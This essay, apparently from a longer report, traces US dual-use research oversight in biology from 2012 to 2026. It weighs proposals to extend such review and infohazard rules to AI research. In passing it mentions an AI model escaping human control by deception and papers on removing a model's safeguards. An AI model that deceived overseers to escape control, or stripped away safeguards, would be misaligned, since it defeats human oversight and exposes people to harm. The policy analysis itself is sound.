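The 2014 policy required investigators to identify when their own projects were within scope. The draft had required them only to report that they were using a listed agent, leaving others to assess the seven effects. Nine of the 14 comments on this point supported having investigators assess the effects too. Four opposed it on the grounds that the judgment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise to make it. OSTP adopted the change.

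She then referred the project to her university's institutional review entity (IRE). An IRE had to have at least five members, including some who understood biosafety and biosecurity, and enough authority from the university to do its job. The university could create a new committee or use an existing one. Most comments on this question favored existing biosafety committees as less of a burden, although a few warned that these committees' members might not know how to recognize DURC.

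With the microbiologist's help, the IRE decided whether her project was DURC. The university then had 30 days to report the decision to the agency that funded her, whether or not the project was DURC. If it was, the university had 90 days from the decision to send the agency a draft risk mitigation plan covering how she would conduct and communicate the research. The agency had to respond within 30 days of receiving the draft and finalize the plan within 60. She might therefore wait five months for an approved plan, and she could not do the research without one. The IRE then reviewed the plan at least once a year.

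### The 2024 policy

In May 2024, the United States government merged the 2012 and 2014 policies with the 2017 guidance and gave institutions a year to prepare (United States Government, 2024). More studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal, according to a *Science* news report reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

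The new policy had two categories. Category 1 replaced the old DURC rules, with a much longer list of agents and nine outcomes instead of seven. The list covered every germ and toxin that the government already regulated as a "select agent", and most of those in the two highest risk groups defined by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. To fall under Category 1, a project also had to fit the definition of DURC.

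Category 2 covered pathogens with pandemic potential, meaning those likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate or severe disease. It did not list specific pathogens, and it included any pathogen that an experiment could be expected to turn into one with pandemic potential. The outcomes of concern were making such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in people, and recreating or using an extinct or previously enhanced one. Research in both categories counted as Category 2.

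Investigators flagged their proposals when they applied for funding, but the IRE reviewed a proposal only after the agency had judged the science and was considering funding it. The university's deadlines of 30 and 90 days still applied, and the agency was to finish its own review within another 90 days if practicable. For Category 1 research, the agency used its own review group, which included experts in science, security and ethics. For Category 2 research, a panel in the agency's parent department reviewed the proposal and advised the agency. Panel members could not report directly to the head of the office that would fund the work. The panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the question equally well, and whether the work was ethically justifiable. A senior official made the final funding decision.

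The policy also required IRE members to step aside if they worked on a project or had a direct financial interest in it, and it required a way for investigators to appeal. Members also had to understand that putting research in either category did not necessarily mean that nobody should do it or publish it.

The definition of DURC changed in two places. It now covered knowledge that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", rather than "directly", and the description of the consequences no longer included the word "broad". Under the old wording, the microbiologist could have argued that her result was not DURC because a terrorist would have to do a little more work on it. The new wording ruled out that argument but still excluded results that need a lot of development. The policy did not define "minor" or specify whose skill to judge it by, although a modification that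 is minor for a good laboratory may be too hard for an amateur.

The 2024 policy was also the first of the three to address computational research. In 2013 OSTP had asked whether to include work done only on computers, such as modeling a listed agent. Two comments favored including it and two asked for guidance if it was included, but the final policy left it out. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that by 2022 the national advisory board was considering the risk from software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, including work with AI, if it could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. Institutions were to consider whether the research should go ahead and, if so, how to share the results and data responsibly.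 This guidance was voluntary and applied regardless of who funded the research.

### The end of the DURC policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF) and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. OSTP did not approve the new policy until July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it to researchers on July 28.

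The US policy in force is therefore no longer called DURC, and the new document uses the phrase only in the titles of the policies it replaces. But it remains the usual term in the debate. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, still published its report on the new policy, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, under the heading "Dual-Use Research".

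The United States Government (2026) defines DGOF as work on a biological agent that aims at, produces or runs a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012, but the policy no longer lists specific agents and now applies to any biological agent. One commenter on the 2013 draft had suggested this change, arguing that a list of pathogens was too rigid. The policy also explicitly covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

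| | 2012 and 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 on a list | A longer list, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | Any biological agent |
| Outcomes | Seven | Nine in Category 1, four in Category 2 | Seven |
| Further test | Fits the definition of DURC | Fits the definition of DURC, or could yield an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Could have significant negative societal consequences |
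| Review above the institution | Funding agency | Funding agency, or its parent department for Category 2 | A single body for the whole government, which advises the agency |
| Research that meets the tests | Needs a risk mitigation plan | Needs a plan, and benefits that justify the risks | Cannot have federal funding |

The biggest change, in the bottom row, is that the earlier policies let agencies fund dangerous research if somebody managed the risk, whereas the 2026 policy forbids them to fund any DGOF research. The microbiologist is deliberately looking for antibiotic resistance, so she could lose her federal funding for a project that in 2024 would have needed only an approved plan and a judgment that it was worth the risk. She might still argue that her work would help doctors, since a footnote allows weighing the value of research that contributes to medical countermeasures.

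Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, and could have the same kind of consequences, is potential DGOF. An agency can fund it once reviewers have checked that it is not DGOF. Whether research is banned or reviewed may therefore depend on whether its risk is "substantial", a word the policy does not define.

### Attestations and the new review body

Before applying for federal money, every life sciences investigator must now decide whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to her answer in writing. If it might be either, she and her IRE must complete a first analysis of risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. The IRE still needs at least five members, all with relevant life sciences expertise and no conflicts of interest. Her institution must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that her answer is correct, and the funding agency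 checks both.

An investigator or institution that gives a false answer may lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life-sciences funding for up to five years. The same can happen to an investigator who fails to recognize and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Once an investigator realizes that her research may have become DGOF, she must stop immediately and notify her institution and the agency within 24 hours.

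An agency that wants to fund potential DGOF must first send the proposal to an independent third-party review body. A single body will serve the whole government, with experts in subjects from microbiology and biosafety to ethics and law enforcement. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and normally finish a review within 90 days. It will report publicly on its recommendations once a year, and it may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which investigators answered no. The body should be more independent of any one agency than the review groups of 2024 were, but the agencies set it up together, government officials sit on it, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

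ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the preparedness office of the US health department, promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones, but the text is not always clear. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another. One passage requires an IRE only where research has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences money. The definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using such a plan to allow potential DGOF, but other parts of the policy permit this.

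Agencies are supposed to resolve these questions in their guidance. In mid-November, a day before the 120 days ran out, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. NIH is keeping the projects it flagged under the executive order on hold until it issues its guidance and the review body exists.

### Publication and computational research in 2026

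Whereas DURC was defined by what somebody might do with the results of research, DGOF is defined mainly by what the research does to a germ. It therefore covers accidents as well as misuse, and its definition no longer includes the word "misapplied". The policy also covers knowledge, because its definition of significant negative societal consequences says they "could include an information hazard". This brings Bostrom's term into US biosecurity policy without a definition or a threshold. Investigators must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they assess their proposals. Read literally, these passages could bar an experiment that had one of the seven outcomes because of what readers would learn from it, even if the germ never left the laboratory.

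The policy does much less once the results exist. Journals "should consider" creating procedures to review potential DGOF, and editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify sensitive details, they must describe their precautions, any restrictions on information that came with their funding, and what their IRE decided. A risk mitigation plan can require an investigator to alert a journal before she submits a paper. ASPR says the policy isn't meant to stop researchers from publishing. An investigator who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop work and report it, but the policy has no procedure for deciding who may see the data she already has.

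The rules are looser still for computational research. They do not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the government distrusts. They do apply when someone seeks federal money to make or modify an agent based on such a design. OSTP will convene agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the 2024 advice that institutions should oversee this work themselves is gone.

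This exemption fits badly with the idea that an information hazard can be a serious consequence, because a design is information. It does make review more practical, since a proposed experiment on a known germ is easier to judge than a general program with thousands of uses. But the rule would not stop someone without federal funding from using a published design to make the agent.

### Arguments for and against the framework

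The DURC policies publicly set a standard of harm and assigned people to apply it, both of which Bostrom's typology had left out. Scientists could check in advance whether the rules applied to them, and critics could ask the government to change a particular clause. The policies assigned each duty to a named person or body, usually with a deadline, so it was possible to tell who had failed. They also required someone with no stake in the paper to agree that the risk was acceptable.

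Some of the government's critics found this persuasive. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized commentary from experts who thought that existing restrictions were insufficient and that the 2024 policy would set concrete rules on whether and how high-risk work could go ahead. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus because it was much clearer than its predecessors. However, he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky research. Institutions had to publish their procedures but not the details of cases, so outsiders could not check how reviewers applied the rules.

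Review by others also depends on the investigator, who has to refer her own work. Several comments on the 2013 draft raised doubts about expertise, and some predicted that institutions would reach inconsistent decisions. The audits and penalties of 2026 should make investigators more careful, but they also give unsure investigators a strong incentive to report harmless work or avoid it altogether.

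Another objection is that lists miss new risks. OSTP kept to 15 agents in 2014 because many institutions had never reviewed DURC, and it promised to consider a longer list later, but that took ten years. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) said policy seldom keeps pace with science and called for more flexible oversight, though she thought the American approach was clearly evolving as new threats emerged. COVID-19 exposed a related weakness in focusing on highly lethal pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board wanted to review work on other pathogens too, because a virus with a low fatality rate had devastated the world by being so contagious.

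The 2026 policy meets this objection by abandoning the list, but a list can also keep harmless work from being restricted. The 2024 policy left the tuberculosis bacterium out of Category 1. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 as possible DGOF concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules, although the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts had already complained that the executive order was vague and too broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted when Lipsitch cautiously supported it. He was also unsure about the policy that followed, warning in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest of a *Science* story, that agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively.

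A mixture of the two approaches seems better than either alone. Category 2 in 2024 described the kind of pathogen it covered rather than listing pathogens, and gave examples of research that would not normally count, such as routine surveillance and vaccine testing. This gave investigators some guidance, and a new virus could still fall within scope.

Scientists have also complained about the burden of oversight. In 2013, eight of the 18 comments on scope predicted that wider coverage would hold back research. The draft would have made institutions review proposals before sending them to a funder, and eight comments objected that much of this work would be wasted because most proposals are never funded. OSTP dropped the requirement, let institutions use their existing committees, and did not require a second plan for projects that already had one. One institution that already screened all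 its genetic engineering and high-containment work expected no extra burden from a wider scope, which suggests that much of the burden comes from setting up a system. The 2026 policy restores checks before submission and requires an attestation for every proposal, which reverses much of what OSTP conceded in 2014.

The greater harm may be the research that nobody does. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious disease and respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. According to 虎嗅网, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government argues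 that the benefits of some experiments can never outweigh the risks. That may be true of recreating smallpox, but it is much harder to defend for every project that alters which animals a microbe can infect.

The most serious gap is that the rules depend on federal money. The horsepox synthesis escaped the 2012 and 2014 policies because horsepox was not on the list and a private company had paid a Canadian laboratory for the work. CISAC's *Strengthen Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, by Megan Palmer, David Relman and others, called for a reset of both global and American policy.

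Institutions that take federal money, including most universities, also face rules on their privately funded research. Under the 2024 policy, agencies with the necessary authority were to make these institutions oversee that research. Under the 2026 policy, the institutions must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all DGOF in the United States would require a new law.

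## Applying dual-use oversight to AI research

The US government can enforce its rules on dangerous biology research because it funds much of that research and can attach conditions to the money. Nobody has comparable leverage over AI researchers, but several groups have proposed that they adopt parts of the system. Of the main proposals, which appeared between 2021 and 2023, some borrowed the practice of having people other than the authors review risky work, and one borrowed the biologists' list of dangerous outcomes.

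### Six recommendations on publication

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is a white paper from a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more in their papers, including the likely consequences of the work, and should make a habit of discussing those consequences with colleagues.
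- Research leaders should review possible consequences while a project can still change, and should commend people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should set up a separate process for papers that may be too harmful to publish in full.

Peer reviewers would judge only how thoroughly the authors had considered the risks, and a mixed group of experts would judge whether the risks were acceptable. Authors would play down a paper's dangers if being candid could get it rejected. Biologists who must refer their own projects for review face the same temptation. The experts could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to the code, rather than having to choose between full publication and none.

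Partnership on AI also suggested exploring an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, preferably before AI had an incident comparable to the anthrax attacks. It acknowledged that the board was an uncertain model. The board had asked scientists to cut details from bird flu research but reversed its position after seeing a revised manuscript, so it never became clear whether they would have complied.

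The white paper lists ways its own advice could backfire. Researchers might treat the new requirements as a box-ticking exercise, or believe they had caught every risk when they had missed a serious one. A published discussion of possible misuses might also give attackers ideas, a risk the white paper calls an "infohazard".

### Review boards inside AI companies

Wasil and colleagues wrote for companies trying to build AI that rivals human abilities. They found that in biology, the board's intervention over bird flu and the voluntary pause that followed had provided time to write new safety standards. But some scientists said they would have published a paper even if the board had objected.

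In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell whoever can fix it and publish only after the repair. Many security teams also label information by how widely it may be shared, from white (anyone) through green and amber to red (nobody beyond the recipients). In nuclear policy, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Similarly, AI companies might find it easier to restrict dangerous information if they promised to share what was clearly safe. Nuclear export controls generally exempt basic research and anything already public, which can tempt a company to publish in order to escape them. Similar controls on AI could create the same incentive.

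Wasil and colleagues drew three proposals from these fields. Each company would have a catastrophic risk review board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim abstracts, pick out the few papers that needed full review, and recommend publication, partial publication or none. Each company would decide whether the recommendation was binding. Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten full reviews at the publication rates of the time, when OpenAI listed 18 papers for 2022. They worried that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed something their bosses were eager to release.

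Researchers would also fill out a questionnaire before any major decision to share information. They would imagine that the release had led to a catastrophe, which the draft tentatively defines as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and describe how it might have happened. They would consider who would benefit and whether a partial release would do as much good. The danger is that people who have already decided to publish will use their answers to justify the decision.

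The most original proposal is "responsive release". A team would write up its finding, timestamp it and store it privately until somebody else published something similar. The team would then publish too and show that it had been first. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram. Responsive release would reduce the harm to researchers' careers from withholding, though the second team would still take some of the credit and somebody would have to decide what counted as similar. If nobody else published within a set period, the first team could choose to publish. For the interpretability researcher with the training speed-up, this would be better than silence, but it would delay her explanation of how networks store information along with the faster training method. Wasil and colleagues would let her appeal on the grounds that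 the safety benefit outweighed the risk.

### Rewriting the biologists' categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed treating research on powerful generative AI as DURC. They used "dual use" to mean technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which excludes things like kitchen knives that simply have good and bad uses. To show that language models qualified, they wrote an AI counterpart for each of the seven categories that the national advisory board had set out in 2007.

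| Effect of the biological research | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | People can use models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or vaccines | Models improve faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, with no robust means of control |
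| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious code or language, and produce text faster than people can control its spread |
| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Low costs widen the range of people who can misuse models |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People depend more on AI and trust other sources less, so abuse does more damage |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

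The left-hand column describes what an experiment does to a germ, so a reviewer can check a proposal against it and often conclude that it doesn't apply. The right-hand column describes language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on language models and generative AI could count as DURC. That may be true, but it gives a reviewer no way to pick out the worrying paper from thousands of others. Some of the AI categories also match their biological counterparts only loosely. For example, the fifth biological category concerns an agent's possible victims, while its AI version concerns the possible attackers.

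That fifth counterpart would, however, cover the researcher's speed-up, because it makes training cheaper. No other category fits it so well.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis's recommendations are mostly about models. They recommend that developers test models against standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, have independent testers look for unintended harm, check the quality of training data, and watermark the output so that people can tell it from human writing. They also advise against filtering so heavily that the language becomes bland. They want criteria for sharing responsibility among developers, users and everyone in between, because they think it unfair to hold researchers liable for everything others do with their systems. Although presented as research oversight, these recommendations amount largely to a product safety program, and none would involve reviewing papers before publication.

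Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded that DURC rules could stop researchers from putting models online and that newcomers might struggle to comply. In biology, they wrote, the board's recommendations had no lasting impact on science, partly because guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They also acknowledged that benefits are hard to weigh when a model has no particular purpose, and that no such framework can address long-term effects on language and culture. They still thought the label was worth having for its symbolic and political value, because it would show that politicians understood how much language models mattered.

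### What came of the proposals

Parts of these proposals were already in practice when they appeared. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had asked authors for statements on the wider impact of their work, and it announced a checklist about six weeks before the white paper. Wasil and colleagues noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. They wanted such practices to also address catastrophic risk.

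The idea of extending DURC itself to AI had less success. In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) reviewed 204 sources and set out to test, among other hypotheses, whether most or all AI development should immediately come under the DURC regime. As support for broadening the regime, the review cited Grinbaum and Adomaitis and several papers that warned of misuse. Even the 2024 US policy's voluntary advice on AI work used nothing like the seven rewritten categories.

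Dual-use research can be confused with the "dual-use foundation models" covered by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. The order's examples of risk included a model escaping human control by deception, which doesn't require anyone to misuse it. But the duties applied to models, so a researcher who published a faster way to train one had nothing to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

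### Joining the two vocabularies

The most direct attempt to combine infohazards with DURC is *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They started from Bostrom's definition of an information hazard but observed that almost any information could fit it. They therefore defined an "information hazard of concern" as one that could seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, with broad consequences, if somebody misapplied it "with no, or only minor, modification".

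They described this definition as synonymous with the DURC definition in the 2024 policy, and the wording is close. But their definition restores the word "broad", which the 2024 policy had removed, and omits the condition that people could reasonably anticipate the danger. It also covers only information, while DURC included products and technologies. It covers more subjects than the old lists of germs because RAND needed rules for its own work on topics such as AI in biology and mirror life.

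The merger gives Bostrom's concept the threshold it lacked, and a procedure to go with it. Before a project gets approval, its leader fills out a form that normally takes less than half an hour and covers the benefits of the information as well as its dangers. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start, and the team repeats both at the end, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody foresaw. The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into one of four recommendations:

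- carry on as normal;
- publish without the hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data;
- share the results only with people who need to know;
- do not do the research.

A project that scored 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, would go ahead, but its authors would publish without the method.

Atanda and colleagues warn that such a grid handles rare disasters badly. It can put a 0.01% chance in the same box as a 1% chance, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They advise users to treat unlikely but very severe cases separately and perhaps to calculate the expected harm directly. Anyone who used the grid for AI would need to take this advice seriously, because many of the harms people fear most from AI are of this kind.

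The merger also drops part of each framing. The word "misapplied" excludes most of what Bostrom called development hazards, in which progress itself causes harm that no one intended. The merger also removes the outside authority of the DURC policies. An "independent review entity", with members from inside and outside RAND, gives advice when the center's leaders choose to convene it, but "all decisions remain internal to the Center". An institution that adopted the framework would have a clearer standard than most AI companies have published, but it would still be judging its own work.

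### How well the analogy holds

Several differences between biology and AI complicate applying DURC oversight to AI. The first is that AI has no equivalent of the list of agents that helped biologists find out whether the rules applied to them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis considered a related objection, that germs exist in nature while people make AI systems. They replied that scientists had also made the bird flu variants at the center of the DURC debate in a laboratory. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help an AI researcher find out whether the rules apply to her. The 2026 US policy has no such list either, but it can work without one because biologists know how to recognize the outcomes it covers, such as greater transmissibility.

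As a partial substitute, Partnership on AI proposed sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories must contain germs. Work might go into a higher level if it made some activity vastly more scalable, enabled the impersonation of people, or radically departed from common machine learning architectures. Hungry Hungry Hippos might have met the last criterion. But Partnership on AI acknowledged in its white paper that the list was incomplete and that AI researchers didn't agree on which research was risky. That disagreement makes it hard for conferences and journals to develop consistent policies.

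A greater difficulty is that a general method has no single misuse. The microbiologist who makes the plague bacterium resistant to an antibiotic can say fairly exactly how a terrorist would use the result. Partnership on AI conceded in a footnote that a new technique for gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, is so far from any application that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many". It advised researchers to focus on what their own contribution adds, cite earlier discussions for the rest, and write more when the advance is larger. This would keep many papers from repeating the same paragraph about surveillance, but it wouldn't help the researcher with the speed-up, whose contribution is large and applies to everything people do with neural networks.

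The DURC definition would exclude her result, because doing harm with it would take far more than a minor modification. Somebody would have to gather data, buy computing power, train a model and then find a use for it. Applied faithfully, the definition would cover a few AI papers, such as one describing a working method for removing a model's safeguards, and leave out most capabilities research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis avoid this outcome by classing the whole field as DURC. They argue that language models are even easier to misuse than germs, because individuals can replicate them cheaply, and cite Alpaca, a model from Stanford. But Alpaca was cheap because its makers started from a model that Meta had already trained at great expense. Their argument therefore applies much more strongly to releasing trained models than to publishing research.

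The lesson from computer security has a similar weakness. In an overview of its work on publication norms, Partnership on AI points out that someone who finds a bug usually knows which company can fix it. Realistic fake video exploits human vision, which nobody can patch. A researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and checking the claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Coordinated disclosure should therefore work for AI findings that resemble software flaws, as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 did, but much less well for general advances.

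Funding is a more practical obstacle. Grinbaum and Adomaitis admitted that public funding gave no leverage over the main developers of language models, which are private companies. They also noted that developers work in many countries, so rules in one might not prevent misuse in another. Any such framework, they wrote, would lack "teeth". They suggested that voluntary commitments or an industry body might do instead, but doubted whether self-regulation would work for companies that have to promote risky products. Wasil and colleagues gave a more developed answer, in which a company could set up its own board now and an outside organization or a government could take over the job later. Until then, oversight would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was meant to restrain. Copying the funding rule would be worse, because it would bind university researchers but not the best-funded laboratories.

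The last difference, and the most important for many people who worry about AI, is that research can accelerate AI progress without anyone misapplying it. A company that reads about the speed-up and uses it to train a better model is using it as the author intended. Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss misuse and unintended harm from models, but they don't treat faster progress as a danger in itself. Wasil and colleagues address it in their questionnaire, which has a section on race dynamics. There, researchers estimate how much the work would speed up the race toward powerful AI and how much it would help the least cautious developers. They also imagine that a rival had released the same result, and say whether they would feel pressure to move faster.

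The questions are good, but the approach borrows only the review board from biology and drops the DURC definition. The answers would also be guesses, and the people reviewing them would work for one of the competing AI companies. Such a board may be tempted to call a result too dangerous to publish when the main reason to withhold it is its value to the company. Its members could sincerely believe the danger is the reason, because secrecy that protects the company's lead also slows its rivals.

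### Biological AI tools

Dual-use oversight fits AI research best when the research is about biology. A model that designs proteins or viruses can contribute to the outcomes that the DURC policies listed, and there are already experts in those outcomes. The US policy of 2026 mostly exempts purely computational work, so recent proposals for oversight have come from outside government.

The Harvard Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new groups abilities that once required a state program. Its chapter on prevention treats biological data, biological AI tools, general-purpose models and the screening of DNA orders as separate subjects for governance. This division is more workable than a single category for all generative AI, because a dataset about dangerous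 viruses is something specific that its owner can withhold.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the research institute GovAI, focuses mainly on accidents. GovAI argues that AI will lead more people to attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training. The old DURC definition would have missed them because it left out accidents. GovAI proposes requiring people to show a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before they get managed access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. It also wants a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI, and rules for when an automated laboratory must stop an experiment and wait for human review.

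A certificate shows that an applicant can handle dangerous material safely, which helps prevent accidents but is weaker evidence of good intentions. GovAI therefore says biosafety is a foundation for measures against deliberate attack but cannot replace them. The proposal also controls the use of a finished model, but if its developers had published the training method and data, a well-equipped group could build its own version without applying to anyone.

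## How much harm justifies withholding

Review boards, questionnaires and certificates all depend on someone's view of how much harm is too much. Bostrom, the US government and AI safety researchers have each written a standard, and their wording differs on how likely and how large the harm must be, and on what kind of harm counts.

### The wording of the thresholds

Bostrom's definition covers true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". It sets no minimum probability or size of harm, so nearly every result in machine learning qualifies. That breadth suits a comprehensive catalog of hazards, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to withhold. Bostrom notes that people commonly presume in favor of knowledge, and he doesn't try to overturn that presumption, so anyone who calls a result an information hazard in his sense still has to argue for withholding it.

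The US government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) required much more. Reviewers had to reasonably anticipate that someone could "directly" misapply the result to pose a "significant threat with broad potential consequences". A result had to meet every part of this definition, so great severity could not make up for a tiny probability. Work that disrupted immunity, one of the seven listed effects, did not count if it had a clinical or agricultural justification.

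A paper could meet the definition and still be published in full. Agencies were to choose measures in proportion to the risk, and some measures added information to the paper. For example, if existing drugs worked against a modified germ, researchers could include that information. Agencies considered cutting material only when other measures fell short, so the policy in effect set a higher threshold for withholding than for review.

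Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, from 2022, does not measure harm at all. It applies only to capabilities that would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Employees should presume that it is dangerous to reveal any of five things to outsiders:

- code that speeds up training;
- a new method of speeding it up;
- a specific new theory from which people could derive such a method;
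- the fact that Conjecture has used a published method for this purpose;
- the fact that Conjecture would like to use one.

The last two items cover techniques that anyone can read about. Conjecture included them because its interest might draw more attention to them, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Under this rule, an employee could commit a violation by asking a keen question about someone else's conference paper. The list also sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a 1% speed-up counts as much as a tenfold one.

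Conjecture said it was so cautious because some leaks do little harm and others do a great deal, and people usually can't tell beforehand which is which. If that is true, a rule that requires employees to estimate the harm will fail when it matters most. But the same uncertainty means employees will keep many harmless things secret, and Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity.

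### Who has to prove the case

When there is little evidence, the side that has to prove its case will often lose. Under the DURC policies, reviewers had to find that a project fit the definition before they could require a plan for it, so doubt favored the researcher. The United States Government partly reversed this in 2026. An investigator whose project might be dangerous gain-of-function research now gets no federal money until reviewers are satisfied that it isn't. Agencies can ask for a faster review only if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. However, investigators who already have results don't have to prove that they are safe to publish.

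Conjecture puts the burden of proof on those who want openness. Any project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress should start out secret, and anyone who wants to refuse a request for secrecy has to justify it. "Conceivably" sets about as low a bar as Bostrom's "may", but Bostrom did not say that anything should follow from meeting his.

### Beren's four conditions

Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher who blogs as Beren, argued for nearly the opposite rule in August 2023. He had come to alignment research convinced that secrecy about dangerous ideas was important, and changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice. He now thought that people should call an AI idea infohazardous only if they had "strong empirical evidence" that it met four conditions:

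- it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS;
- it works on real machine learning systems at scale;
- machine learning researchers do not already know about it;
- it is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Beren's main reason is that nothing corrects people who overrate their own ideas. Suppose a researcher thinks of a way to improve training and decides it is too dangerous to share. Nobody can tell her it is wrong. She probably won't test it, since building it would be capabilities work, and she has little reason to spend days searching the literature for an idea she doesn't mean to pursue. She comes to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to have, and is quicker to see the next one as dangerous too. Beren adds that people gain status by claiming to have dangerous ideas, which gives them another motive to do so.

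He had often heard people call an idea extremely infohazardous, then found that it had been in the literature for years with mixed results. He argues that a gap in the literature is weak evidence of novelty, because researchers struggle to publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried the obvious idea, found that it didn't work and moved on without leaving a record.

Beren gives no examples, and a reader of *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, asked for some. The only one came from a commenter with no inside knowledge, whose understanding was that people at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and had decided to keep it quiet shortly before other researchers published it. If the story is true, it supports only part of Beren's case, because others soon published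 the idea, but it did work and was powerful.

The second condition, evidence that the idea works at scale, is the hardest to defend. Gathering that evidence is expensive and means doing the capabilities research that a cautious person wants to avoid. She would have to build the dangerous thing, and perhaps tell the colleagues who run the computers, before she was entitled to keep it quiet. But Beren says that someone who finds a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it, and he presents the essay as a correction to overuse of the label rather than a case against all secrecy.

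### Byrnes's objection

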